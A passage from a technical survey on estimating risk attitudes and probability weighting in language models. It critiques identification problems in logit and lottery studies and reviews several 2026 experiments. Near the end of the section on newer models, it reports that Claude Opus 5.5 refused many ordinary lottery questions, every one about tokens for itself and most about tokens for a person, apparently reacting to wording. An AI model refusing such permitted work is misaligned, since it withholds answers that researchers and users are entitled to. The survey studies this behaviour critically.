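The softmax rule can also mislead when the researcher estimates the curvature of utility at the same time. Take the common utility function u(x) = x^(1−r)/(1−r), which becomes ln x at r = 1, and where a higher r means more risk aversion. An agent chooses between $30 for certain and an even chance of $100 or $10, with s = 0.02:

| r | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Utility of $30 minus expected utility of the gamble | Probability of choosing $30 |
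|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $31.62 | −0.053 | 7% |
| 1.5 | $23.09 | 0.051 | 93% |
| 2 | $18.18 | 0.022 | 75% |
| 3 | $14.07 | 0.002 | 52% |

The gamble gets steadily worse for the agent as r rises, yet beyond a certain point the agent chooses it more often. This happens because a high r shrinks all the utilities, so the difference between them becomes small relative to the noise. An agent that takes the $30 three-quarters of the time could therefore have an r of either 2 or about 1.13.

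Apesteguia and Ballester, in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, showed that the standard use of random utility for risk preferences can have this defect, and warned that it may bias estimates or leave the parameter unidentified. Researchers can avoid it by adding the error to the certainty equivalents, which always fall as r rises, or by letting r vary from answer to answer. The problem does not arise for w(p) if the researcher has already measured the utilities, because a higher weight on a lottery's only prize always makes the lottery more attractive.

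### Prelec's formula and estimates without one

Most researchers estimate one or two parameters of a formula instead of a separate weight for each probability. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, also gives his function a second parameter, b:

w(p) = exp(−b(−ln p)^a)

Setting b = 1 gives the one-parameter version. When a is below 1, that version's curve crosses the line w(p) = p at p = 1/e, or about 0.37, where its slope is a.

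Prelec derived the formula from assumptions about preferences. The most important, which he called compound invariance, concerns what happens when winning takes several successes in a row. For example, someone might be indifferent between $10,000 for certain and a 1/2 chance of $30,000, and also between a 1/2 chance of $10,000 and a 1/6 chance of $30,000. If winning takes two successes, the 1/2 chances become 1/4 and the 1/6 chance becomes 1/36. Compound invariance then requires that if this person finds some amount x for certain as good as a 1/4 chance of $30,000, they also find a 1/4 chance of x as good as a 1/36 chance of $30,000.

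The first two answers in this example are enough to find a. They imply that w(1/6) is the square of w(1/2), which in Prelec's formula means a = 0.73 for any utility function and any b. Single-prize lotteries cannot separate utility curvature from probability weighting, but this confound therefore affects only b. Fixing b at 1 removes the confound only by assumption.

The two formulas nearly agree where most experiments take place, but not below that range:

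| Probability | 1992 function, g = 0.61 | Prelec, a = 0.65, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.186 | 0.179 |
| 1% | 0.055 | 0.067 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0036 | 0.0145 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 0.0040 |

At one in a million, Prelec's weight is 18 times as large as the 1992 function's. His function also becomes less sensitive to proportional differences as chances get smaller. Doubling the chance from one in a million to two in a million raises his weight by only 20%, compared with 53% under the 1992 function. Prelec considered this realistic because two chances in a million feel much the same as one. Few experiments test chances this small, so the function's shape there is a guess, and an agent's answers at 1% and 10% provide almost no evidence for or against it.

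A formula can also fix the shape of the curve in advance. The one-parameter version of Prelec's function, with a below 1, always overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. Wilcox (2023), in *Unusual Estimates of Probability Weighting Functions*, assumed no formula for either utility or weighting and estimated both from people's choices between pairs of options. He usually found that most people were "optimists", who overweight the best outcome at every probability. An inverse-S curve cannot represent them, but Prelec's two-parameter version can, with a = 1 and b below 1. In one experiment, Wilcox included pairs whose options shared a similar feature that people might be inclined to ignore. This flattened the estimated curves, so part of the familiar shape may come from the questions. His estimates still depend on assumptions about choice noise.

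A learned agent can answer thousands of questions, so it makes sense to estimate a free weight at each tested probability first and fit formulas afterwards. Rival formulas should then be compared by how well they fit the original answers. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* converts each certainty equivalent into an implied weight as an intermediate step, but bases its final comparison on the likelihood of the certainty equivalents themselves.

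### Reading preferences from logits

Researchers can skip the sampling with some language models. Before producing each token (a word or a piece of one), a language model computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these logits into probabilities with the softmax rule, using the temperature as s. Buchanan and Foster (2026) proved in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this is exactly a random-utility model in which the logits are the values. If the answer is a single letter, A or B, the difference between the two logits is the strength of preference. Researchers can read this difference directly from a model with public weights, rather than inferring it from choices as economists must do with people.

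The softmax rule gives a value to every token in every prompt, even if the language model favours whichever option comes first. The proof therefore doesn't establish that the logits follow one set of preferences across many prompts, which has to be tested empirically.

Buchanan and Foster tested 12 language models on a choice between two portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation. The returns ranged from 2% to 18% and the standard deviations from 10% to 55%. Seven of the models had public weights, so they needed to read the logits only once for each pair of portfolios. For the other five, they asked each question in the estimation set 20 times at a temperature of 1 and counted the answers.

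They presented every pair of portfolios twice, with the labels swapped the second time. Suppose the logit of A exceeds that of B by 2.0 in the first version and by 0.8 in the second. Half the difference between these two gaps, 0.6, is the preference for the portfolio that was A in the first version. The remaining 1.4 of the first gap is a preference for the label or position A. Qwen 3 (14B) had an average position effect of this size, enough to turn even odds into four to one.

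Position mattered most when the options were close. For the language models with public weights, Buchanan and Foster counted how often a model picked the same letter before and after the options were swapped, which meant that position had decided the choice. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% of those where the estimated utilities were equal. Certainty equivalents come from such close comparisons, so swapping the options is necessary.

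Six tests then checked whether the answers were coherent enough to represent with a utility function:

| Test | Requirement for a perfect score | Scores of the 12 language models |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Only the offered labels get any probability | 0.758 to 1 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios get equal probabilities | 0 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with higher return and lower risk gets the higher probability | 1 for all |
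| Transitivity | If A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C | 0.857 to 1 |
| Continuity | Between a worse and a better portfolio there is a point of indifference | 1 for all |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding an inferior third portfolio does not change the odds between the first two | 0.122 to 0.920 |

A score of 0.5 on the reflexivity or independence test means the odds are wrong by a factor of three. The independence results are troubling, because an inferior option that almost no agent would choose should not affect the choice between the others. But both scores also depend on the overall scale of a language model's logits. Doubling all the logits lowers the scores without changing the preferences.

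To estimate risk aversion, Buchanan and Foster assumed quadratic utility. The value of a portfolio with mean return μ and standard deviation σ is

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

and the logit difference is κ times the difference in value. A positive β means risk aversion, while κ measures how decisively the language model responds. Since V changes in a straight line with β, the problem that Apesteguia and Ballester identified does not occur. These are the estimates, with the independence scores alongside:

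| Language model | β | κ | Independence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.003 | 0.311 | 0.644 |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.003 | 0.632 | 0.322 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.004 | 1.482 | 0.122 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.004 | 0.393 | 0.498 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.488 | 0.586 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 1.044 | 0.802 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.005 | 0.162 | 0.763 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.005 | 0.284 | 0.503 |
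| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.381 | 0.301 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.008 | 0.249 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.920 |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.011 | 0.098 | 0.824 |

All 12 are risk averse, but they differ enough to make different choices. An agent choosing between a portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation and one with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation should take the riskier one if its β is below 0.0057. By these estimates, eight of the language models would take it and the four at the bottom of the table would not.

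However, the ranking is sensitive to how the question is worded. Buchanan and Foster repeated the estimates with two other wordings for the seven language models with public weights. The β of Ministral 3 fell from 0.011 to 0.004 with both. The β of Llama 3.1 (8B) fell from 0.009 to 0.006 with one and to 0.00015, almost risk neutral, with the other. Llama's β therefore varied slightly more across wordings than β varied across all 12 models with the original wording. The standard errors of the original estimates, at most 0.0004, don't include this variation.

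None of the 12 models reasoned before answering in the main experiment. When Buchanan and Foster asked four of them to explain their reasoning first, β fell in two and rose in two, and the position effect grew in all four. Logits read before any reasoning may therefore be a poor guide to how an agent chooses after deliberating. The logits of its final answer letter depend on the argument it has just written, so measuring such an agent requires sampling many complete answers.

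Buchanan and Foster also tested their method on a language model whose risk attitude they had chosen. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8B) until its logit differences matched a target utility function. Extra training terms penalised position effects and changes caused by an inferior third option. On new menus, the estimate was 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001 and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. They write that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but by their own standard errors, the targets are about 4 and 3.5 standard errors away, respectively. The estimates are still close enough for most purposes. However, the training imposed the same quadratic utility that the estimator assumes, so this shows only that the estimator works when its assumption is true.

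This study cannot reveal w(p), because no menu stated the probability of any outcome. A 1% chance of $1,000 has a mean of $10 and a standard deviation of about $99.50. A coin flip between winning $109.50 and losing $89.50 has the same mean and standard deviation. The two gambles would look identical in the menus, although an agent that overweights small probabilities would value them very differently.

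The perfect monotonicity scores come from a test of mean-risk dominance, in which the dominant option has a higher mean and a lower standard deviation. Buchanan and Foster take the scores as evidence that the language models respect stochastic dominance, but neither kind of dominance implies the other. A sure $11 mean-risk dominates a 1% chance of $1,000 but does not first-order dominate it, since only the lottery can pay $1,000. Conversely, a coin flip between $10 and $20 first-order dominates a sure $10 despite its higher standard deviation. A language model could therefore score perfectly on these menus and still choose first-order dominated lotteries.

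Neither limitation comes from the logits, because the same readings would work with lotteries that state their odds. The certainty equivalent would then be the sure amount at which the corrected logit difference is zero.

### Testing the estimates

Researchers can test an estimation procedure before asking the agent anything. They simulate an agent with known parameters, generate its answers to the planned questions and check whether the procedure recovers those parameters. The agent with a 5% error rate is a small example of this test, which counting lottery choices fails. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) reports 50 such simulations for a choice model intended for language models. Estimates of how reliably the agent picks the best option had little overall bias. Estimates of the other parameters had wider intervals that narrowed more slowly with more data,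 and their errors were correlated. A procedure can therefore measure an agent's consistency well but its preferences badly, so a simulation for risk weighting should report separately how well the procedure recovers w(0.01) and w(0.0001).

Recovery shows that the method works for agents that resemble the choice model, and predicting new choices tests whether a given agent does. Wang, Li and Chen insist that a fitted utility function is evidence about a language model's risk attitude only if it predicts the language model's behaviour well, so they tried many families of utility function. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026), a fitted model of a sampling task predicted held-out choices better than each agent's own choice frequencies did, in all 38 combinations of agent and condition. That is encouraging, but choice frequencies are a weak baseline. A weighting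 function should at least predict better than an expected-value maximiser with a fixed error rate. It should also predict choices at probabilities left out of the fitting, since predicting choices about a 1% chance from other choices about 1% chances barely tests the shape of the curve.

Good predictions are weak evidence for a formula that could have fitted almost any data. Fudenberg, Gao and You (2026), in *Could It Have Fit Anything?*, measured this flexibility for lotteries with two prizes. They generated artificial sets of certainty equivalents, requiring only that each lie between the lottery's prizes and that none fall when a prize or the chance of the larger prize rose. They then fitted each theory to these sets and divided its average squared error by that of expected value. A result of 0 means that the theory fits every such set exactly, and 1 means that it fits no better than expected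 value.

A version of prospect theory with one parameter for utility and two for weighting scored 0.123, so it removed about 88% of the error on patterns that no theory of risk had produced. Fixing one of the weighting parameters raised the score to 0.584. Yet the two versions predicted the real answers of 179 people almost equally well. The extra parameter made the theory much harder to refute but not noticeably more accurate. Each weighting parameter also added more flexibility than the curvature of utility did, which is a particular concern when the researcher wants to estimate the weights.

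The probabilities in that exercise ran from 0.05 to 0.95. Anyone fitting a formula to chances of 1 in 10,000 should repeat it with the actual questions, because the freedom to choose a parameter matters more at such small probabilities. Raising Prelec's a from 0.6 to 0.7 changes the weight of a 50% chance only from 0.45 to 0.46, but it cuts the weight of a 1-in-10,000 chance from 0.023 to 0.009.

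## What has been measured in language models

Researchers have been testing language models with lotteries since at least 2024, and their results often seem to conflict. Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Decision-Making Behavior Evaluation Framework for LLMs under Uncertain Context*, proposed measuring risk preference, probability weighting and loss aversion, and fitted prospect theory to the models' choices. Several later studies use the same method. It is still unclear whether the fitted numbers describe anything lasting. Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, begin by asking whether such choices show stable regularities at all.

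### Fitting prospect theory to lottery choices

Wang, Lin and colleagues gave seven language models the 35 lottery pairs that Tanaka, Camerer and Nguyen had designed for Vietnamese villagers. They asked each question 256 times and fitted the 1992 weighting function. They used two measures to check whether prospect theory described the choices at all. The first is the average gap between the predicted and observed shares of choices, which they wanted to be no more than 0.20. The second is McFadden's pseudo-R², which compares the theory's log-likelihood with that of a coin flip and is 0 if the theory predicts no better than the coin. They required it to be at least 0.10.

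The table gives their estimates, along with the weight of a 1% chance that the formula produces at each g:

| Language model | Utility exponent | g | Implied weight of 1% | Average error | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.585 | 0.753 | 3.0% | 0.332 | 0.092 |
| Mistral (7B) | 0.534 | 0.577 | 6.3% | 0.155 | 0.132 |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 0.429 | 3.645 | 0.000005% | 0.047 | 0.116 |
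| Qwen 2.5 (14B) | 0.503 | 0.896 | 1.6% | 0.257 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 0.598 | 0.867 | 1.8% | 0.161 | 0.225 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.447 | 2.888 | 0.0002% | 0.115 | 0.206 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.495 | 0.814 | 2.3% | 0.134 | 0.225 |

Llama 3.1 (8B) and Qwen 2.5 (14B) fail both tests, so Wang and colleagues conclude that prospect theory does not consistently explain how language models choose. The five models that pass have very different probability weights. Mistral appears to overweight a 1% chance sixfold, while Qwen 2.5 (7B) and GPT-5 Mini appear to ignore it. These weights are extrapolations, because the lowest probability in the lotteries was 10%. The loss-aversion coefficients also vary widely, from 0.01 to 4.

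The confidence intervals measure only sampling error, which is tiny because each language model gave 8,960 answers. The interval for Llama's g is therefore narrow, from 0.740 to 0.767, even though the theory describes Llama's choices badly.

The utility exponents look more consistent, and Wang and colleagues interpret values between 0.4 and 0.6 as steady risk aversion. However, their choice rule has no separate noise parameter, which amounts to fixing the noise level s at 1 for every language model. Under this rule, an agent with linear utility and no probability distortion would take the better option in the first row of the first series 99.95% of the time. If its exponent were 0.5 instead, it would do so 78% of the time. A language model that answers inconsistently will therefore tend to get a low exponent and look risk averse, even if its errors have nothing to do with risk.

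The prompts also included up to 15 earlier decisions, so one answer could influence the next, which limits what the estimates can show. The comparison with people is loose because the human weighting parameter in the study's table, 0.685, comes from the Vietnamese experiment, which used Prelec's function. The same number means something different in the 1992 function.

Wang and colleagues then replaced the percentages with words. They first had each language model choose between a percentage chance of $100 and a chance described in words, such as "very unlikely", and looked for the percentage at which it chose each option half the time. People equate "very unlikely" with about 10%. The models' figures ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 31% for Llama 3.1 (8B). The lowest percentage offered was 5%, so Gemini's 2.5% means only that it almost always chose the 5% chance over the "very unlikely"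 one.

Next, they rewrote the lotteries with pairs of phrases chosen to match each language model's own conversions, and estimated the parameters again. The match was sometimes poor. For Qwen 2.5 (32B), the phrases that replaced 10% and 90% were equivalent to 32% and 68%. The match was close for Qwen 2.5 (14B), at 11% and 89%, but its g still rose from 0.90 to 1.74 when both options used words. Extrapolated to a 1% chance, the first value implies a weight of 1.6%, which is mild overweighting, and the second implies a weight of 0.03%, which is near neglect.

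### Gains and losses in stories

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, is more favourable to prospect theory, finding that it often predicts how language models choose. He calls his experiments the first tests of the theory on language models, though Jia and colleagues had fitted it the year before. He tested a different part of the theory, namely whether language models take more risk when a situation is described as a loss than when it is described as a gain, and did not estimate weights.

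Payne wrote scenarios with three options of equal expected value. In one, a coach has two minutes left in a championship game. In the gain version, the game is tied, and the coach can choose a certain advantage of 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point or a 25% chance of 2 points. In the loss version, the team trails by 15 points, and the options prevent the deficit from growing by the same amounts. Five language models each answered each version 25 times.

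The results depended heavily on the story:

| Scenario | Safest option, gain version | Safest option, loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 89% | 8% |
| Career change | 42% | 87% |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% |

The championship game and the border dispute show the expected pattern. The career scenario shows the opposite pattern in all five language models, and the merger shows little difference. The effect disappeared when Payne gave two language models, GPT-4o and o3, a purely mathematical version of the choices.

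The championship result is the largest, but it is weak evidence for prospect theory. A coach who cares only about winning should also take a small but certain advantage when the game is tied and gamble when far behind, because options with equal expected points can give different chances of winning. Prospect theory also predicts the gain version badly. With Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters, the certain half-point and the 25% chance of 2 points are worth nearly the same (0.543 and 0.535), yet the language models took the sure option 89% of the time and the long shot less than 1% of the time.

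Payne disagrees with Wang and colleagues less than their conclusions suggest, because a language model can take more risks when losing, as Payne often found, without making choices that fit one utility function and one weighting function. Both studies also found that wording strongly affects choices. In Payne's scenarios, how often a language model calculated expected values had little relation to the size of the effect, so an agent can do the arithmetic and still base its choice on the scenario's story.

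### Reasoning and conversational models

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* covers more language models and compares them with 360 people in the United States who answered the same questions. Its 20 language models include seven commercial ones and 13 with public weights, six of which are intermediate versions saved during training. Everyone chose between the options in three pairs:

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected values |
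|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.7 and 0.8 |

The researchers also presented each pair of options as losses. They varied the order of the options and asked for either no explanation, a one-sentence explanation or a brief mathematical argument. These variations produced 36 prompts with stated odds, and each language model answered each prompt ten times.

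The language models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, chose much like an expected-value maximiser. For the commercial reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), the correlation with the maximiser's choices ranged from 0.86 to 1. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, answer more directly and had correlations below 0.5. Changing the order of the options, describing gains as losses or asking for an explanation often changed the conversational models' choices but had little effect on the reasoning models.

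Neither group behaved much like people. Among the commercial language models, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest correlation with the human participants, at 0.42. The human choices correlated only 0.14 with expected-value maximisation, probably because the researchers picked pairs on which people tend to depart from it. Describing gains as losses changed the conversational models' choices more than it changed people's, so an agent that is sensitive to framing is not necessarily imitating human risk attitudes.

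The split between the groups remained when the researchers reworded the opening of the prompt. The average correlation was 0.91 between pairs of reasoning models and 0.31 between a reasoning model and a conversational one. The researchers suspect that training in mathematical reasoning explains the difference. Three pairs of lotteries are still a narrow basis for calling an agent an expected-value maximiser. The reasoning models picked the option with the higher expected value even when the expected values differed by about 1%, as in the first pair, but none of the lotteries included a probability below 10%.

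The gap in the paper's title is the difference between choosing from a description and choosing from a history. In the history format, the language model was given a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs from each option, drawn at random from the same lotteries, instead of percentages. With this format, every commercial language model moved away from maximising expected value and towards the human answers. The change was large for conversational models and modest for most commercial reasoning models, although several reasoning models with public weights changed dramatically. People, by contrast, came closer to maximising expected value.

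Longer histories reduced the gap for many language models, so the limit on how much text they can process is an unlikely cause. A short history may not include a rare event at all, so an agent that gives the event no weight may never have seen it. A list of 20 payoffs has a 12% chance of omitting a 10% event and an 82% chance of omitting a 1% event. With 100 payoffs, the chance of omitting the 1% event is still 37%.

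### What the fitted weights mean

The same study fitted prospect theory to the choices, using the 1992 weighting function, though the paper attributes it to the original theory of 1979. For described lotteries, the three commercial reasoning models have values of g between 0.81 and 0.84 and utility exponents between 0.81 and 0.87. The researchers describe these values as relatively close to 1, but taken literally, they would substantially distort low probabilities. With g = 0.81, a 1% chance gets a weight of 2.4%.

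It is doubtful that the data can identify g for these language models. Every option in the three pairs has a single prize and otherwise nothing, so the utility exponent and the weights can make up for each other. Agents with any of these four pairs of parameters would choose the option with the higher expected value in all three pairs:

| Utility exponent | g | Weight of a 1% chance | Value of a 1% chance of $1,000 | Value of a 1% chance of $100 on top of a certain $1,000 |
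|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | 0.81 | 2.4% | $13 | $2.34 |
| 1 | 1 | 1% | $10 | $1.00 |
| 1.33 | 1.16 | 0.48% | $18 | $0.49 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.01% | $10 | $0.01 |

The first row has GPT-5.1's reported parameters. From its g alone, we would expect GPT-5.1 to value a 1% chance of $1,000 at more than twice its expected value of $10. With the fitted curvature included, it would value the chance at only $13. The four agents would price this lottery similarly, though they give the 1% chance very different weights. The different weights become important when a small chance is added to a large certain amount, because utility is then nearly linear over the relevant range and can no longer offset them. The first agent would pay more than 200 times as much as the last for the extra chance of $100.

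The study's own estimates show the same ambiguity. Two reasoning models from the Olmo 3 family have a g of 1.16 and an exponent of 1.33, as in the third row of the table. They fit the theory almost perfectly, and so does GPT-5.1, with a g of 0.81. One set of estimates implies that small probabilities are overweighted and the other that they are underweighted, although the choices are practically the same. The reported 95% interval for GPT-5.1's g is 1.14 to 1.22, which excludes the estimate of 0.81. The fitting procedure probably found two good solutions and took the estimate from one and the interval from the other.

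When the lotteries are shown as histories, g is between 0.99 and 1 for the three commercial reasoning models and ranges from 0.71 to 1.07 for the reasoning models with public weights. The commercial models' values probably differ from those for described lotteries because the histories allow more precise estimates of the parameters. Each pair appeared with eight different random histories, which gave the researchers many more distinct lotteries than the three described pairs. It would be strange if these models distorted probabilities that they could read but not those that they had to count.

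The human estimate is even less certain. The human g for described lotteries is 0.79 in the main version of the choice model, which has separate noise parameters for gains and losses, but 0.13 in the version with a loss-aversion coefficient and one noise parameter. Both versions have an average squared error of 0.004, so they fit equally well on that measure. The 95% interval in the main version runs from 0.01 to 2.21. At the upper end, a 1% chance would get a weight of 0.004%.

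The lower of the two estimates, 0.13, also produces a weighting function that makes no sense. With that value, the 1992 function gives a 1% chance a weight of 1.9% and a 50% chance a weight of 0.9%, so the agent would prefer the smaller chance of the same prize. The researchers trace the discrepancy to the loss-aversion coefficient. When every outcome is a loss, this coefficient and the noise parameter both multiply every utility, so only their product affects the choices. The researchers advise caution with the individual parameters and rely mainly on the difference between the two groups of language models, a contrast that does not depend on g.

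The conversational models have a further problem, because neither version of the choice model can represent choices that depend on which option comes first. GPT-4.1 has a g of 2.17 in one version and 1.30 in the other, and the correlation between its predicted and actual choices is only about 0.5. These values of g should not be treated as GPT-4.1's attitude to small probabilities.

### Newer models and even bets

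*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measures certainty equivalents for bets with two equally likely outcomes, which avoids fitting several parameters at once. The researchers test nine recent language models in their main panel and compare older and newer versions from seven families. They find that most newer models are closer to risk neutrality than older ones and less affected by the details of the question.

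In one series of tests, models chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens, otherwise nothing, and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens. The average certainty equivalent was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The gamble's expected value is 10, but GPT-5.6's average is still consistent with risk neutrality because the sure amounts were whole numbers. An agent that gambles when offered 9 tokens but takes the sure option at 10 gets an estimate of about 9.5.

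The researchers then varied details that should not matter. The table shows how much the certainty equivalent moved, in tokens. The first column of figures is a standard deviation across repeated runs, and the others are the largest differences between versions of the question:

| Language model | Repeated runs | Order of options | Amounts shown together or separately | Answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
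| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.950 | 1.459 | 0.431 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 | 0.022 |

Opus 5 was the least stable of the four models. Its certainty equivalent changed by almost 1.5 tokens depending on whether it was shown all the sure amounts at once, while those of the other three hardly changed. The text of the paper describes Opus 5 as "substantially more stable" than the others, but the entries measure variation, so larger numbers mean less stability.

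Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer language models are stable because they calculate the expected value and act on it, which gives the same answer however the question is worded. Showing the options together or asking for reasoning made the older GPT models' choices closer to risk neutral. This fits the explanation because both changes make the calculation easier.

Yet the older language models could usually do the calculation. The researchers examined 13,538 answers that went against expected value. Most models, old and new, had stated an expected value in at least 93% of their answers of this kind, and the figure was rarely wrong. Several older models then chose against it because of the scenario, much as Payne had found. Newer models more often ignore the scenario, and the share of answers that followed expected value without discussing the scenario rose from 35% in GPT-4o to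 93% in GPT-5.6.

Language models can also depart from expected value consistently. In scenarios where a low outcome triggered a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge, some models were risk averse, but rewording the question barely changed their certainty equivalents. An agent that follows a firm rule to avoid outcomes that trigger the consequence can be as consistent as one that calculates expected value.

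Even the most stable language models do not always maximise expected value. In another experiment, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk neutral at $10, but at $10 million its certainty equivalent was about 8% below the expected value. Over the same range, this discount grew from about 5% to 15% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5. The certainty equivalents of two smaller models, Qwen 3 (8B) and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed within 4% of the expected value at all stakes.

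This finding conflicts with the formulas in the earlier studies. The gambles differed only in scale, so an agent with power utility and any fixed weighting function would apply the same percentage discount to all of them. A growing discount requires a different utility function or some other way for caution to depend on the size of the stakes. Tests of small probabilities usually need large prizes, so a researcher who assumes power utility could mistake this growing caution for a low weight on the chance of winning.

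For some language models, the certainty equivalent also depended on who or what benefited. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had a certainty equivalent of 9.60 tokens when it chose for itself and 7.76 when it chose for a person. For Opus 5, the figures were 9.10 and 7.98. For GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 5, the two figures were almost the same. An estimate based on choices a model makes for a client may therefore not apply when the model manages its own budget of computing time.

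Opus 5 is the main exception to the trend. It was strongly risk averse in six of 13 realistic scenarios, while most other language models were close to risk neutral in nearly all of them. In one scenario, a pension fund could earn a guaranteed annual return or take an even chance of 12% or 2%. Opus 5 calculated that the riskier option had a higher expected return, but chose a guaranteed 6% because a shortfall would hurt retired teachers. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also cautious in this scenario.

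Some of what the study counts as risk aversion may be a difference in what the agent values. In a scenario about an AI system's freedom to act without human review, Opus 5 chose to make 14 of every 100 decisions independently rather than take an even chance of 80 or 10. Its stated reason was that it did not value independence for its own sake. Using the certainty equivalent to measure risk aversion assumes that more independence is better, so an agent that disagrees will seem extremely averse to risk. The researchers acknowledge that the written reasons may not reveal what produced the choice, but those reasons are enough to make the label of risk aversion doubtful here.

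Mikaelson and colleagues left Claude Opus 5.5 out of their main analysis because it refused so many questions. It refused every choice about tokens for itself and 69% of those about tokens for a person. In the scenario about independence, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first. Opus 5 refused none of its 17,750 questions. They describe the refusals as a more extreme form of risk aversion, but also suspect that they are reactions to the wording. The second interpretation is more convincing, because a dislike of risk would not disappear when the order of the options is reversed. The refusals leave Opus 5.5's risk attitude largely unknown.

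### Probabilities below 5%

None of these experiments offered a lottery with a stated winning or losing chance below 5%:

| Study | Lowest stated chance in its lotteries | Form of the small-probability evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 10%, or 5% when compared with a phrase | Extrapolation from a fitted formula |
| Payne | 25% | None |
| *Mind the (DH) Gap!* | 10% | Extrapolation from a fitted formula |
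| Mikaelson and colleagues | 50% | None |

Mikaelson and colleagues list their restriction to even bets as a limitation and note that rare, extreme outcomes may be especially important for safety. Risk neutrality on even bets does not determine how an agent will treat such outcomes. For example, an agent with linear utility and Prelec's weighting function (a = 0.65, b = 0.88) would give a 50% chance a weight of 50%, making it risk neutral on every even bet, but it would give a 1% chance a weight of 9%.

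The best reason to expect newer language models to weight probabilities accurately is that they often calculate expected values. An agent that multiplies 0.5 by 20 can multiply 0.01 by 1,000 just as easily, and if it acts on the result, its implicit weight for a 1% chance is 1%. It is reasonable to guess that GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash weight a 1% chance accurately when the stakes are a modest number of tokens. The guess is much less secure for a 1% chance of bankrupting a pension fund, because these models became more cautious as the stakes rose and when retirement savings were involved.

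Rare losses have been studied least. Wang and colleagues tested losses only at a 50% chance, and the lowest chance of a loss in *Mind the (DH) Gap!* was 10%. That study's main choice model also used the same weighting function for gains and losses, so it could not detect an agent that weights the probabilities of gains and losses differently. We therefore do not know how much any of these language models would pay to remove a 1% chance of losing $1 million. The fitted formulas would give answers ranging from almost nothing to several times the expected loss.

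## How training gives an agent a risk attitude

An agent that learns only from experience will give up no reward to prevent an accident it has never seen. An event with a probability of 0.001 has about a 90% chance of not occurring in 100 independent trials (0.999^100 = 0.905), and about a 37% chance of not occurring in 1,000. After a run without the event, the agent acts as if w(0.001) were zero, even though its code doesn't specify a risk attitude.

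### Rare events in small samples

Estimates of a rare event's probability from small samples are correct on average. Suppose the event has a 0.1% chance of occurring in each trial, and 1,000 agents each see 100 trials. About 905 never see the event and estimate its probability at zero. About 91 see it once and estimate 1%, which is ten times too high, and the remaining few see it more than once. The estimates still average 0.1%. But if the event is a loss of $1 million, about nine agents in ten will pay nothing to avoid it, and most of the others will pay up to $10,000, when the expected loss is only $1,000.

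People face the same problem when they learn about options by trying them. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues let participants sample two options as often as they liked before making one choice that counted. Participants typically stopped after about 15 draws in all, and they chose as if rare outcomes mattered less than their probabilities warranted. Those who read the probabilities instead chose as if rare outcomes mattered more. Sampling error can explain part of this gap. With seven or eight draws from an option, a 10% outcome fails to appear 43% to 48% of the time. Language models that see a list of past payoffs, as in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, have the same difficulty.

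More experience helps an agent weigh rare events correctly only if the agent uses that experience. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had language models choose repeatedly and learn from the results. On average the models underweighted rare events, much as people do, but they relied far more heavily than people on the latest outcomes. If an agent considers only the last ten outcomes, an event with a 1% chance will be absent from them about 90% of the time, however long the agent has been learning.

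### Why epsilon-greedy learning avoids variance

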